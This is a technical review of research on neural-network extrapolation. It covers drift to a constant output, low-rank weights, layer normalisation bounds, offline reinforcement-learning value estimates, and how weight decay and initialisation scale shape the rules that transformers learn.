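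A rank-one weight matrix turns every input into a multiple of a single vector. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, measured closeness to rank one by dividing a matrix's spectral norm by its Frobenius norm. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and 1/√2 (about 0.71) for a matrix that stretches two perpendicular directions equally and removes all others.

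The argument relies on spreading amplification over many layers. Suppose a two-layer network with Frobenius norms of at most 3 classifies the data with margin 1. A network with 100 layers can compute the same function with a Frobenius norm of at most about 1.44 per layer. At least one training input has length 1 or less but needs an output of size 1 or more, so the layers' spectral norms must average at least 1. Most of each layer's small Frobenius norm must therefore come from its strongest direction. The table gives the lower limits on the average ratio in a minimum-norm network.

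| Layers | Classification | Squared error, non-negative targets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Limit | 0.71 | 1 |

For classification, the limit is 0.71 because the construction uses two channels per layer. ReLU removes negative numbers, so a network that must output both positive and negative numbers carries f(x) in one channel and −f(x) in the other. The theorem therefore shows a tendency towards few directions, not necessarily one.

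For squared error, the limit of 1 applies only to networks with the smallest possible norm, and gradient flow is not known to find such networks without explicit weight decay. Timor and colleagues give a counterexample with two training points and a two-layer network. A rank-one first layer could fit both points exactly, but gradient flow from small starting weights ends with a rank-two layer whenever it fits them. In an experiment of this kind, 79 of 288 runs reached negligible loss, and none of them came close to rank one.

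### Three theorems and their conditions

Proposition 4.1 of Kang and colleagues gives a lower limit on the size of features for familiar inputs. It assumes that the network classifies every training point with a margin of at least γ and that each of the L layers has a spectral norm of at most C₀^(1/L). The later layers can then enlarge the features by a factor of at most C₀, so an output of size γ requires features of size at least γ/C₀. This limit holds on average for new inputs from the training distribution, with high probability and up to an error that shrinks as the training set grows. The error can be large in deep networks because it includes a constant of at least C₀^(3L/2), which is 32,768 when C₀ = 2 and L = 10.

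Theorem 4.1 concerns OOD inputs. It assumes that a shallower and narrower network could meet the conditions of Proposition 4.1 with margin 1. The proof also assumes that training reaches the global minimum of the norm, which the result on gradient flow does not guarantee. Each layer then has one special direction. If the OOD features at any layer have an average component of at most ε along that direction, the average output size is at most about

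C₀·(ε + C₂^(−1/L)·√((L + 1)/L)),

where C₂ is a constant. As the network gets deeper, the second term in the brackets tends to 1. Since C₀ cannot be below 1, the formula allows OOD outputs as large as the training margin even when ε is zero. It therefore doesn't prove that outputs fade.

Part of the problem is an algebraic error. The factor 1/√2 in the classification theorem of Timor and colleagues is the same at every depth, but Kang and colleagues absorb it into a constant that they raise to the power 1/L, which tends to 1 as the depth L grows. Their claim that every layer becomes almost rank one depends on this step. The mechanism could still hold if the proof were corrected, because a network with a few strong directions would still give small outputs for features outside all of them. The theorem assumes that OOD features lie outside those directions, and the alignment measurements support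 this assumption.

Proposition 4.2 adds a bias to the output and assumes that the weights and the bias converge in direction. The bias then has the sign of the sum of the labels at the margin points, the training points that the network classifies least decisively. If these points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, the bias points in the direction of the OCS. But the mix can differ. If 80% of the training labels are positive, the OCS for the exponential loss is 0.69, but if three margin points are positive and three are negative, their labels sum to zero. The proposition also determines only the direction of the bias. The size of the bias keeps growing during training, while the OCS is finite.

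### Drift without weight decay

Kang and colleagues did not vary weight norm, so their experiments cannot show that small weights cause the drift. The models for OfficeHome, SkinLesionPixels and UTKFace drifted even though they were trained without weight decay, so explicit weight decay is not necessary for the drift.

The implicit preference for small norms might still explain these three cases, but the theorems do not cover them. SkinLesionPixels and UTKFace are regression tasks, for which the result about margins does not hold. All three models also used Adam instead of plain gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies margin maximisation for Adam and defines the margin relative to a chosen norm. The solution with the largest margin depends on that norm, so a result about the sum of squared weights may not apply to another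 optimiser.

Fading depends on how unevenly each weight matrix stretches different directions, not on the size of the finished weights. Uniformly rescaling a bias-free ReLU network does not change how large its OOD outputs are relative to its outputs on familiar inputs. A small norm can contribute to fading only by making training concentrate the weights in a few directions. DARE does the reverse, and in its two-moons test the features of an OOD point grew from layer to layer. This is compatible with the finding that features fade, because the networks have different weights in the directions that the training data barely use.

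Regression experiments give more direct evidence about weight decay. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, trained networks on tasks that included imitating the control signals of simulated robots. They measured how much of the variation in the last-layer features lay outside a flat subspace with as many dimensions as the network had outputs. A substantial part did when weight decay was zero or very weak. Stronger decay left almost no variation outside the subspace, a state they call regression collapse.

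Collapsed networks often lost even more variety within that subspace. A running robot's six control signals varied in about 5.3 independent ways, but one collapsed network's features varied in only 3.6. Collapsed networks also had higher test errors. Dropout and greater depth could also produce collapse with little or no weight decay, so depth might contribute to the drift of the models trained without decay. Andriopoulos and colleagues report errors on ordinary test data, so their experiments support the link from weight decay to fewer feature directions but do not test whether fewer directions lead to constant OOD outputs.

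In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) studied how the rank of weight matrices falls during training in image, speech and language models. He also tried to make ensemble members learn different features by penalising similarity between their internal representations. In image classification, this made simple classifiers built on the features more accurate on out-of-distribution data. In language modelling, no version of the method did better than an ordinary ensemble.

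A search for independent replications of the drift itself found none.

### Inputs that push outputs away from the constant

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first is a set of adversarial digits, which they made by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. These images had a higher OOD score than ordinary digits, but the classifier's predictions for them were further from the OCS. Their features were also larger than usual in every layer, perhaps because the attack aligns the features with the strong directions of the weights.

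The second exception is a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Blurring the faces made the network's features smaller and brought its predictions closer to the OCS. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, made the features larger and pushed the predictions away. The predicted ages rose with the noise, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to read uneven texture as wrinkles.

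In both exceptions, larger features coincided with outputs further from the OCS, as the proposed mechanism implies. They also show that a high OOD score is not enough to predict drift. An unfamiliar input can contain a strong version of a pattern that the network uses, and the network's output may then be more extreme than any it produces on the training data.

### Drift and linear growth in the same network

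ReLU networks extrapolate linearly along rays, and their classification confidence usually tends to 1. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also grows without limit. A single GELU neuron flattens on one side, but the network diverged on both. These results need not contradict the drift to a constant, because they concern a different change to the input.

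Suppose a network computes f(x) = v·x, where v has length 1, and the training inputs lie close to v or −v, so the outputs are near 1 or −1. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a random input of length 1 is nearly perpendicular to v and typically gives an output of about 0.02 or −0.02, because 1/√3072 is about 0.018. Multiplying that input by 100 gives an output of about 1.8 or −1.8, larger in magnitude than on the training data. The output therefore drifts to a constant, zero, when the input's direction moves away from the training data, but grows linearly with the input's length.

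Blur, noise and changes of style mostly change an image vector's direction rather than its length, since pixel values cannot exceed a fixed limit. Theorem 4.1 also restricts inputs to length 1 or less, while the theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns inputs whose length grows without limit. A network with one input variable has no perpendicular direction, which may be why the drift appears in images and text but not in the one-variable examples.

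Limiting the pixel values does not guarantee drift, though. Hein and colleagues found that their ordinary classifiers stayed confident on enlarged noise images even with pixel values in the valid range. Kang and colleagues saw drift in their CIFAR-10 tests, but they added noise to photographs, so the two kinds of noisy image can evidently produce opposite behaviour.

Outputs can also become constant for reasons unrelated to weight norm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses a classifier for tables that takes labelled examples along with each query and uses attention to weigh the examples. If a query is so unusual that every attention head gives all the examples about the same weight, the network receives only their average. The paper proves that all such queries get the same prediction. That prediction depends on how the model processes the average and need not be the OCS.

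### Using the constant to abstain

Drift to a constant output can be useful if that output is a cautious choice. Kang and colleagues tested this in selective classification, where a system may name a class or abstain. A correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one scored −4 and abstaining scored 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average.

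One network was trained with squared error to predict the reward of every option, and the system chose the option with the highest prediction. The network's optimal constant solution (OCS) is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstains when its predictions reach the OCS. The comparison was an ordinary classifier that always chose its most probable class. Its OCS is the distribution of training labels, which doesn't include abstaining.

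On CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, the reward-predicting system abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar. The two systems earned similar rewards on familiar data, but the reward-predicting system earned increasingly more than the other as the shift grew. It came fairly close to an ideal system calibrated on the shifted data.

The ordinary classifier is a weak baseline because it had no way to abstain. At these rewards, naming a class is better than abstaining only if its probability is above 80%, so a simple alternative is to abstain whenever the classifier's confidence is lower. Drift also reduces that confidence, so this rule might recover much of the difference without a special loss. Kang and colleagues say they did not aim for the best possible method. Both approaches fail on inputs like the adversarial digits, where the system should abstain but the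 predictions move away from the constant.

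## Networks with layer normalisation

Kang and colleagues attributed the drift towards a constant output to how training changes the weights. Layer normalisation instead limits extrapolation through the architecture. It also removes the direct link between a layer's weight norm and the function the network computes.

### Weights that can grow without effect

A layer with n neurons first computes z = Wx + b. Layer normalisation then replaces each value zⱼ with

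(zⱼ − μ)/σ,

where μ is the mean of the n values and σ is their standard deviation. For example, (1, 3, 8) has mean 4 and standard deviation 2.94, so it becomes (−1.02, −0.34, 1.36). A transformer splits a text or an image into pieces called tokens, and, as *Stronger Normalization Free Transformers* (2026) explains, layer normalisation computes a separate μ and σ for each token.

Multiplying W and b by a positive number a also multiplies z, μ and σ by a, which cancels in the normalisation. For example, the values (10, 30, 80) give the same three outputs as (1, 3, 8). The layer's weight norm therefore gives no direct information about the function. A reward for large weights, like the one in DARE, could increase the layer's weights indefinitely without changing any output or the training loss.

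The cancellation has limits. Most implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so scale still matters when the activations are tiny. Many also multiply the result by a trainable gain, and neither the gain nor the weights of later layers are scale-invariant. In many transformers, the normalisation acts on the sum of several layers' outputs, so scaling up the weights of just one of those layers changes its share of the sum.

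The norm still affects training. Multiplying the weights by *a* divides the gradient by *a*, so the fraction by which a plain gradient step changes the weights, called the effective learning rate, is divided by *a*². Doubling the weights therefore divides this rate by 4, or by about 2 under Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient. Rescaling the weights leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is at right angles to them. Each plain gradient step therefore lengthens the weight vector, and the effective learning rate falls unless weight decay counteracts the growth.

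Too much decay causes the opposite problem. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, showed that shrinking scale-invariant weights by a factor of 10 makes the loss 100 times more sharply curved along those weights. Gradient descent is then stable only if the weight norm is at least

√(ηρ/2),

where η is the learning rate and ρ is the curvature times the squared norm, a product that rescaling does not change. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 800, the weights become unstable below a norm of 2.

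Li and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with layer normalisation, batch normalisation or neither. Stronger weight decay caused sudden jumps in the training loss only in the normalised networks. The researchers also saw more jumps under stronger decay in a 187-million-parameter transformer and a ResNet50. In normalised networks, the strength of weight decay can therefore affect extrapolation by changing how training proceeds, even though the final norm of a scale-invariant layer has no effect of its own.

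### Unbounded outputs without normalisation

Ziomek and colleagues base their theory on the NTK solution for very wide networks. With one training input u and target t, the average output at x over random initialisations is k·t, where k = Θ(x, u)/Θ(u, u) and Θ is the NTK. In a ReLU network without layer normalisation, Θ(su, u) grows roughly in proportion to s when s is large, so a single training example with a nonzero target is enough to make the average output grow without limit along the direction of u.

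Theorem 3.1 of Ziomek and colleagues establishes this more generally, for fully connected networks whose activation function satisfies φ(ax) = aⁿφ(x) for positive a, with n above 0.5. ReLU satisfies this with n = 1. The average output is a weighted sum of the kernel's values between the new input and each training input. The proof uses training inputs whose pairwise cosine similarities are all positive. The kernel values then grow together, and the proof shows that the growing terms cannot cancel along every training direction.

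The theorem proves that at least one dataset has this effect, but not all do. For example, if every target is zero, the average output is zero everywhere. Ziomek and colleagues add that random inputs in high dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular to one another, so their condition on the dataset rarely holds there. They suggest this partly explains why Kang and colleagues saw outputs drift to a constant instead of growing. The argument is weaker for raw images because pixel values are never negative, so two images cannot have a negative cosine similarity unless preprocessing shifts the values.

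### How one normalisation layer bounds the kernel

According to Theorem 3.2, a single layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps Θ(x, x) below some constant C for every input. As an input moves outward along a ray, with length proportional to s, the activations before the normalisation also grow in proportion to s. Dividing by σ removes this growth, so the weights after the normalisation receive inputs of limited size.

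Weights before the normalisation still receive growing inputs, but the normalisation divides the effect of any change in those weights by σ, which grows at the same rate. The two factors cancel in the slope of the output with respect to each weight, and the kernel is a sum of products of these slopes. The proof by Ziomek and colleagues expresses this as a ratio of two functions of the input's length that have the same leading power.

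The result is simplest if the normalisation comes straight after the first linear layer. The kernel then depends on the two inputs only through

S(x, x′) = (x·x′/d + σ_b²) / √[(‖x‖²/d + σ_b²)(‖x′‖²/d + σ_b²)],

where d is the number of input variables and σ_b is the scale of the starting biases. Ziomek and colleagues call this the soft-cosine similarity. The table compares a training input at 1 with other inputs, for d = 1 and σ_b = 1.

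| New input x | −100 | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top line of the formula | −99 | −9 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| S(x, 1) | −0.70 | −0.63 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The top line grows without limit, while S settles at about 0.71 on the right and −0.71 on the left. The average trained output therefore levels off on both sides, possibly at different values. With more input variables, it levels off along every ray, at a value that can depend on the ray's direction.

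### The bound on the average output

Theorem 3.3 uses the bound on the kernel to bound the average output. The kernel can be written as a dot product of feature vectors, and Θ(x, x) ≤ C means that no feature vector is longer than √C. After training, the average output is the dot product of the feature vector of x and a fixed vector that depends on the training data, so it stays bounded for all x.

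For N training examples, Ziomek and colleagues give the bound

N·√(C·max|y|/λ_min),

where max|y| is the largest target in absolute value and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix for the training inputs. This formula has an error. With one training example and normalisation after the first layer, λ_min equals C, so a target of 4 gives a bound of 2. But the trained network outputs 4 at the training input. The usual argument for kernel regression gives

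√(C·N/λ_min)·max|y|,

which equals 4 in this case. The correction leaves the main conclusion intact, because the new bound is also finite for any fixed dataset.

A finite bound can still be much larger than any target. Suppose two training inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.99 with each other, so λ_min is 0.01. If their targets are 1 and −1, the corrected bound is 14.1. To give very different outputs for two similar inputs, a network has to amplify the small difference between them, and this amplification can carry over to other inputs. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that their bound describes the worst case and may be far from typical behaviour.

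The result extends to other common activation functions, including GELU. It also extends to a wide range of architectures, including some with convolutions and attention, provided the network begins with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation.

### Averages and individual networks

The theorem bounds the average output over random initialisations, not the output of each network. An extended version in the paper's appendix puts the absolute value inside the average, which would limit the typical size of individual outputs. This version cannot hold with the same formula, because the formula gives zero when every target is zero, but individual networks still keep the random part r(x) of the NTK solution away from the data.

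For a network of finite width, a simpler argument shows that individual outputs are bounded. The squares of n normalised values sum to n, so their vector has length √n however far the input is from the training data. If the spectral norms of the later layers multiply to K, and the whole signal passes through the normalisation, no two outputs can be more than 2K√n apart. With n = 128 and K = 1, the limit is 22.6. The weight norms of the later layers therefore help to set the range of possible outputs. This argument gives no bound for infinitely wide networks, because √n grows without limit.

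Ziomek and colleagues had to take training into account because, even with layer normalisation, there may be no single bound that covers all the weight settings that minimise the training loss (Proposition 3.4). For example, consider a variant of the earlier neuron c·ReLU(x − 10) in which a layer has two neurons, with values x − 10 and 0. Normalisation turns these values into (−1, 1) if x is below 10 and (1, −1) if x is above 10. Applying ReLU to the first value and multiplying by c then gives 0 below 10 and c above it.

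If every training input lies below 10, every value of c fits the data equally well. The function is bounded for any c, but if c is a million, the output at x = 12 is also a million. Gradient descent leaves c at its starting value. In the theorem, the random starting weights and the path of gradient descent rule out such extreme solutions on average.

The example also shows that a bounded output can change abruptly, since the function jumps from 0 to c at x = 10. Adding a typical constant of 10⁻⁵ to the variance replaces the jump with a slope that reaches about 158c. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that normalisation layers can reduce a network's Lipschitz constant exponentially in the number of such layers. That reduction must depend on conditions this small network violates, because normalisation greatly amplifies small differences when σ is close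 to zero.

### One-input fits and larger proteins

Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with layer normalisation on the sine wave, line and parabola described earlier. Plain ReLU networks had continued the trend beyond the data, but these networks levelled off soon after the data ended, whether the normalisation came before the first hidden layer, the last or both. Their kernels also levelled off at large inputs, while the plain network's kernel kept growing.

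Of these functions, levelling off suits only the sine wave, because any sloping line eventually has a larger error than a constant within the wave's range. It is wrong for the line, which the plain network continues correctly. For the parabola, a constant is a worse approximation than a rising line far from the training data.

The first practical test used a public dataset of 45,730 protein structures with nine measured features. The task was to predict how far a protein's atoms are from their positions in a reference structure. The researchers trained on 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested on the other 10% and on all the larger proteins. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions explain. Always predicting the average target of the test set would score 0. The values are averages over ten random starts,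 with 95% confidence intervals. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

| Method | R², larger proteins | R², familiar sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before both hidden layers | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.01 |
| Before the first only | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.01 |
| Before the second only | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.60 ± 0.01 |
| No normalisation | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.01 |
| XGBoost | 0.27 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.01 |

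Layer normalisation made little difference for proteins of sizes seen in training, but it reduced the squared error on larger proteins by about 28%. The network without it made more extreme predictions, and its errors rose fastest with surface area. These results support the claim that normalisation prevented harmful growth in the predictions.

Boundedness is probably not the whole explanation. XGBoost's output is also bounded, because decision trees assign constants to regions of the input space, yet it did slightly worse than the plain network. The normalised networks must also have learned something about the larger proteins that still held outside the training range.

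Their outputs also stayed varied. A model that gave every larger protein the same prediction could not score an R² above 0, and an R² of 0.50 requires the standard deviation of the predictions to be at least 29% of that of the targets. This is direct evidence that the outputs varied usefully across inputs, which the theorem does not guarantee.

### Age prediction for an unseen group

The second practical test used UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled with age and ethnicity. Ziomek and colleagues trained on images labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian and used the remaining label, Others, as the OOD group. *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) counts 1,692 Others images among the 23,705 in the dataset, but the test used only the ones in the validation set. A fixed, pretrained image network extracted features, and two trainable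 layers of 128 neurons predicted age from them.

With normalisation only before the first trainable layer, the average R² over 250 random starts was 0.68 on the familiar groups and 0.47 on the unseen one. With normalisation before both layers, the averages were 0.66 and 0.42. Normalising only before the second layer gave a lower score on the unseen group but still clearly beat the plain network. The position of the normalisation therefore mattered more here than for proteins. Ziomek and colleagues point out that their theory predicts bounded outputs for every position, but not equal accuracy.

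Individual runs differed widely, even though the average output was bounded. The 95% confidence interval for normalisation before both layers was ±0.05 on the unseen group. With 250 runs, this implies that the runs' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4, if the interval follows the usual formula.

This experiment is also a less direct test of the theorem. Plain and normalised networks must eventually differ as features become unusually large, but an unfamiliar ethnicity label doesn't imply unusually large features. Normalisation may have improved the predictions by changing what the layers learned within the normal range of features.

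### What normalisation discards

A bounded output is a poor choice if the real trend continues. Suppose a network learns y = 2x on inputs up to 5 and then levels off at 10. At x = 100, its error is 190. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks require continuing a linear trend, and they do not claim that normalisation solves extrapolation in general.

Normalisation can also hide how far away an input is. In the one-variable example, the soft-cosine similarity between 100 and 1,000 is 0.99996, so the network treats the two almost identically, which is a form of feature collapse. An ensemble of such networks can disagree at both inputs, but its disagreement will hardly increase from 100 to 1,000. Inputs in different directions can still give different outputs, so variability is lost along each ray, not across all OOD inputs.

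Layer normalisation does not prevent the drift to a constant, which Kang and colleagues also observed in networks that use it. The theorem allows this drift because a constant output is bounded.

### Value estimates on unseen actions

Runaway extrapolation can damage training in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. A value network estimates the total future reward that will follow an action. Its training target is the immediate reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next action, which is sometimes absent from the training data. An overestimate for that action raises the target, which raises the network's estimates further.

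Errors can grow with each round of training. Suppose the discount is 0.99 and raising the estimate for a familiar action by 1 raises the estimate for the unseen next action by 1.05. Each round then multiplies an error by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and after 100 rounds the error is about 48 times larger. If the second estimate rose by 1 or less instead of 1.05, the error would shrink.

In the NTK formula, this factor is k = Θ(x, u)/Θ(u, u). Without normalisation, it can exceed 1 and grows as x moves outward. If layer normalisation follows the first linear layer, Θ(x, x) is the same for every input, so k cannot exceed 1. In a very wide network with this normalisation, correcting the estimate for one action changes the estimate for any other action by at most the same amount.

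*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) proposed layer normalisation for this problem two years before the theorems of Ziomek and colleagues. The paper shows that the norm of the last weight layer limits the value estimates, even for actions outside the dataset. It also reports that adding normalisation to a two-layer ReLU network prevented extreme extrapolation. This approach has the advantage that the system can still choose unfamiliar actions, which some earlier methods explicitly discouraged.

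Later experiments support the practical benefit of layer normalisation. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) trained simulated robots on datasets cut to 10% or 50% of their size, where estimates often diverged, and added components to the learning algorithm one at a time. Two standard stabilising techniques helped, and adding layer normalisation then substantially increased the total score over nine tasks. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that normalising the value network made training faster and more stable on two simulated robots, with three random starts each. Both papers measured performance and stability, so some of the gain may come from easier optimisation on familiar actions as well as from better extrapolation.

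*Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) makes the stronger claim that normalised value estimates for unseen actions are unlikely to go far beyond the values in the data. The bound alone does not establish this. If the last layer takes 256 normalised features and has a weight norm of 5, estimates can reach √256 × 5 = 80, even if the values in the data never exceed 10. Training can also increase that norm, so the last layer's weights still affect how large an error can become.

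### Bounded activations without scale invariance

A network can keep its activations bounded without making them independent of weight norm. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces layer normalisation with a scaled tanh function and reports stable training and high performance in language and vision models. Ziomek and colleagues speculate that this works because very wide layers with normalisation have a similar S-shaped response to growing inputs. However, tanh does not cancel a change in the size of the weights. Making the preceding weights ten times larger can raise the input to tanh from 0.5 to 5, and so its output from 0.46 to almost 1, but would leave the output of layer normalisation unchanged.

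## Transformers trained with different weight decay and initial scale

A bound on a network's outputs doesn't determine which function the network learns. If several rules fit the training data equally well, weight decay or the size of the starting weights may influence which one the network applies to unfamiliar inputs. Most tests of this idea use small transformers and artificial tasks so that researchers can write down the competing rules in advance and check each output against them.

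### Three rules for bracket strings

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly, with every training string satisfying both or neither. Under EQUAL-COUNT, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. NESTED adds the condition that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones, as in a correctly written formula.

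The OOD test used 1,000 strings that had equal counts but incorrect nesting. Some networks labelled these strings by a third rule, FIRST-SYMBOL, under which a string is true if it begins with an opening bracket.

| String | Kind of input | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | FIRST-SYMBOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Training | True | True | True |
| `()))` | Training | False | False | True |
| `())(` | OOD | True | False | True |
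| `))((` | OOD | True | False | False |

FIRST-SYMBOL gets about half of the false training strings wrong. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so none of them used FIRST-SYMBOL there.

Li and colleagues count an OOD answer as correct if it agrees with NESTED. A network that follows EQUAL-COUNT therefore scores 0%, and one that follows FIRST-SYMBOL scores about 55%. The 55% comes from the makeup of the test set, not from any understanding of brackets. Among strings of 20 brackets with equal counts, 1 in 11 is correctly nested, and all of those begin with an opening bracket. Once they are removed, 55% of the remaining strings begin with a closing bracket, and FIRST-SYMBOL correctly labels these false.

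### What weight decay changed

The networks had one, two or three layers, and the weight decay strength was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Each combination of depth and decay had 30 networks, which differed in their starting weights, the order of the data and the number of attention heads.

Without weight decay, 18 of the 30 one-layer networks learned FIRST-SYMBOL and the other 12 learned EQUAL-COUNT. With weight decay, all 60 learned EQUAL-COUNT. If each network follows its rule exactly, and true counts as 1 and false as 0, the variance of the outputs at `))((` is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 across the networks trained without decay and zero across those trained with it.

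Variability across inputs also fell. A FIRST-SYMBOL network labels some OOD strings true and others false, with a variance of about 0.25, whereas an EQUAL-COUNT network labels them all true. The drop is partly due to how the test set was built, since a perfect NESTED network would also give every string the same label.

The training data fit EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED equally well, so whether decay led to the intended rule depends on which one the user intended. If the goal was to recognise correct nesting, decay made all the one-layer networks give the same wrong answer for every OOD string. An ensemble of networks trained without decay would at least have given conflicting answers for the 55% of strings that begin with a closing bracket.

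Decay had the opposite effect on two-layer networks, which already tended towards NESTED. None of them learned FIRST-SYMBOL, and only 2% scored below 20%. Decay made them reach high OOD accuracy more reliably, and at the strongest setting all 30 learned NESTED by Li and colleagues' classification. Most learned it only approximately, with 15 of the 90 two-layer networks scoring 90% or more. Only 3 of all 270 transformers labelled every OOD string false.

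In three-layer networks, weight decay again increased the preference for EQUAL-COUNT, although the networks' behaviour varied greatly. So it made networks more consistent, but the rule it favoured depended on depth.

Li and colleagues' attempt to predict the rule from the training settings supports the same conclusion. They fitted a model that used depth, number of heads and decay strength to rank new networks by how likely they were to follow NESTED. When the model was fitted to networks with similar settings, it ranked a random NESTED network above a random non-NESTED one 95% of the time. When the fitting data included no network with the same combination of depth and decay strength, the figure fell to 54%, close to chance.

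Li and colleagues suggest that FIRST-SYMBOL comes from a leftover circuit, a group of weights that is useful early in training. The network later learns to suppress this circuit, but only on familiar strings. Weight decay would shrink such a circuit, much as it shrinks the unused weight c in c·ReLU(x − 10). In support of this, many one-layer networks that ended with EQUAL-COUNT after training without weight decay had passed through a stage with about 55% OOD accuracy. The researchers did not isolate the circuit.

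Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data also sometimes changed OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. Li and colleagues found a similar split in 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", some moved the main verb's auxiliary to the front ("Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"), while others moved the first auxiliary ("Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"). All 79 were trained with the same settings and no weight decay, so the experiment shows that random differences can determine which rule a transformer learns, but it does not test the effect of weight decay.

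### Small starting weights and composed rules

The bracket networks all used the same initialisation scale, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied it in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*. Their transformers received a number followed by two symbols, each standing for an operation. Symbol 1 added 5, symbol 2 added 1, symbol 3 subtracted 2 and symbol 4 subtracted 8, so the answer to "23, 1, 2" is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29. Any other numbers in the input did not affect the answer.

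Four symbols make 16 ordered pairs. The researchers trained the transformers on the correct composed answer for 14 of them. For (3, 4), they taught a wrong answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10, and they left (4, 3) out of training. A network that had learned the separate operations would answer x − 10 for (4, 3), while one that treated it as a reordered copy of (3, 4) would answer x − 6.

Networks with small starting weights tended to produce x − 10, and those with larger ones tended to produce x − 6. Still larger weights led to errors even on pairs the network had seen, especially in deep networks. In the two-layer networks that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, the starting weights of a layer with 400 inputs had a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the x − 10 case and 0.05, the common default of 1/√400, in the x − 6 case.

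In the networks with small starting weights, the first layer combined the number with each symbol separately. In the other group, it merged the two symbols first, so later layers received similar inputs for (3, 4) and (4, 3). Small starting weights also produced weight matrices with only a few strong directions. Kang and colleagues associate similar low-rank layers with drift, but here they accompanied a useful rule.

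Neither kind of output variability clearly differs between the two answers. For any set of numbers x, x − 10 and x − 6 have the same variance, so a network can switch from one rule to the other without changing how much its outputs vary across inputs. The experiment tests which rule a network extrapolates with, and provides little evidence about how varied its extrapolations are.

For each random start, Zhang and colleagues trained with nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers separately. Their main diagram therefore shows which answers a given scale can produce with a suitable learning rate, not how often it produces them.

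A separate test varied weight decay and the learning rate in three-layer networks with the default initialisation scale. Within a certain range, higher values of both led to the composed rule more often. This time the pair (3, 4) was missing from training as well, so the networks saw no wrong answer for it.

*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the same group's earlier work. The researchers held out both orders of one pair and varied the size of the starting weights. With the largest weights, the networks failed on new examples of pairs seen in training. With intermediate weights, they handled those pairs but not the held-out ones, and with small weights they handled both. Stronger weight decay shifted the results in the same direction as smaller starting weights.

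One comparison in the 2025 experiments does concern variability across inputs. The two unseen orders have the same correct answer, since subtracting 2 and then 8 gives the same result as subtracting 8 and then 2. Among networks that failed on the unseen pairs, those with larger starting weights often gave different answers for the two orders, while those with smaller ones mostly gave the same answer. Larger starting weights therefore made the outputs more varied in a case where they should have been identical.

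### Is smaller always better?

*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) disputes the recommendation to make the starting weights as small as possible. The task had eight operations, each a random reshuffling of 16 symbols. Two-layer transformers were trained on 45 of the 64 possible pairs of operations and tested on the other 19.

Without weight decay, accuracy on the new pairs was only 13–17% at every initialisation scale Ali tried. The best average, 90%, came from moderate decay and starting weights at 0.8 times the usual scale of 1/√(number of inputs). Tripling that decay lowered accuracy to the level without decay, except at the smaller scales. In a test with 12 random starts per scale, all 12 networks reached at least 84% at 1.1 times the usual scale, but only 8 passed 50% at half the usual scale.

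Ali explains the failures at small scale with a simplified linear model that can fit the data in two ways. One part of the model stores a separate answer for every pair and grows at a rate that does not depend on the starting scale. The other part learns the shared rule at a rate proportional to the square of the starting scale. Halving the starting weights therefore makes the shared rule four times slower to learn, and training may end before the network has learned it.

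Training time could explain why this result differs from that of Zhang and colleagues. Their 2024 networks learned the composed rule after starting with weights at about 0.17 times the usual scale, far below the half scale in Ali's test. But those networks trained for roughly 92,000 steps, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 in Ali's test. The tasks and networks also differ, so the comparison makes this explanation plausible but doesn't establish it.

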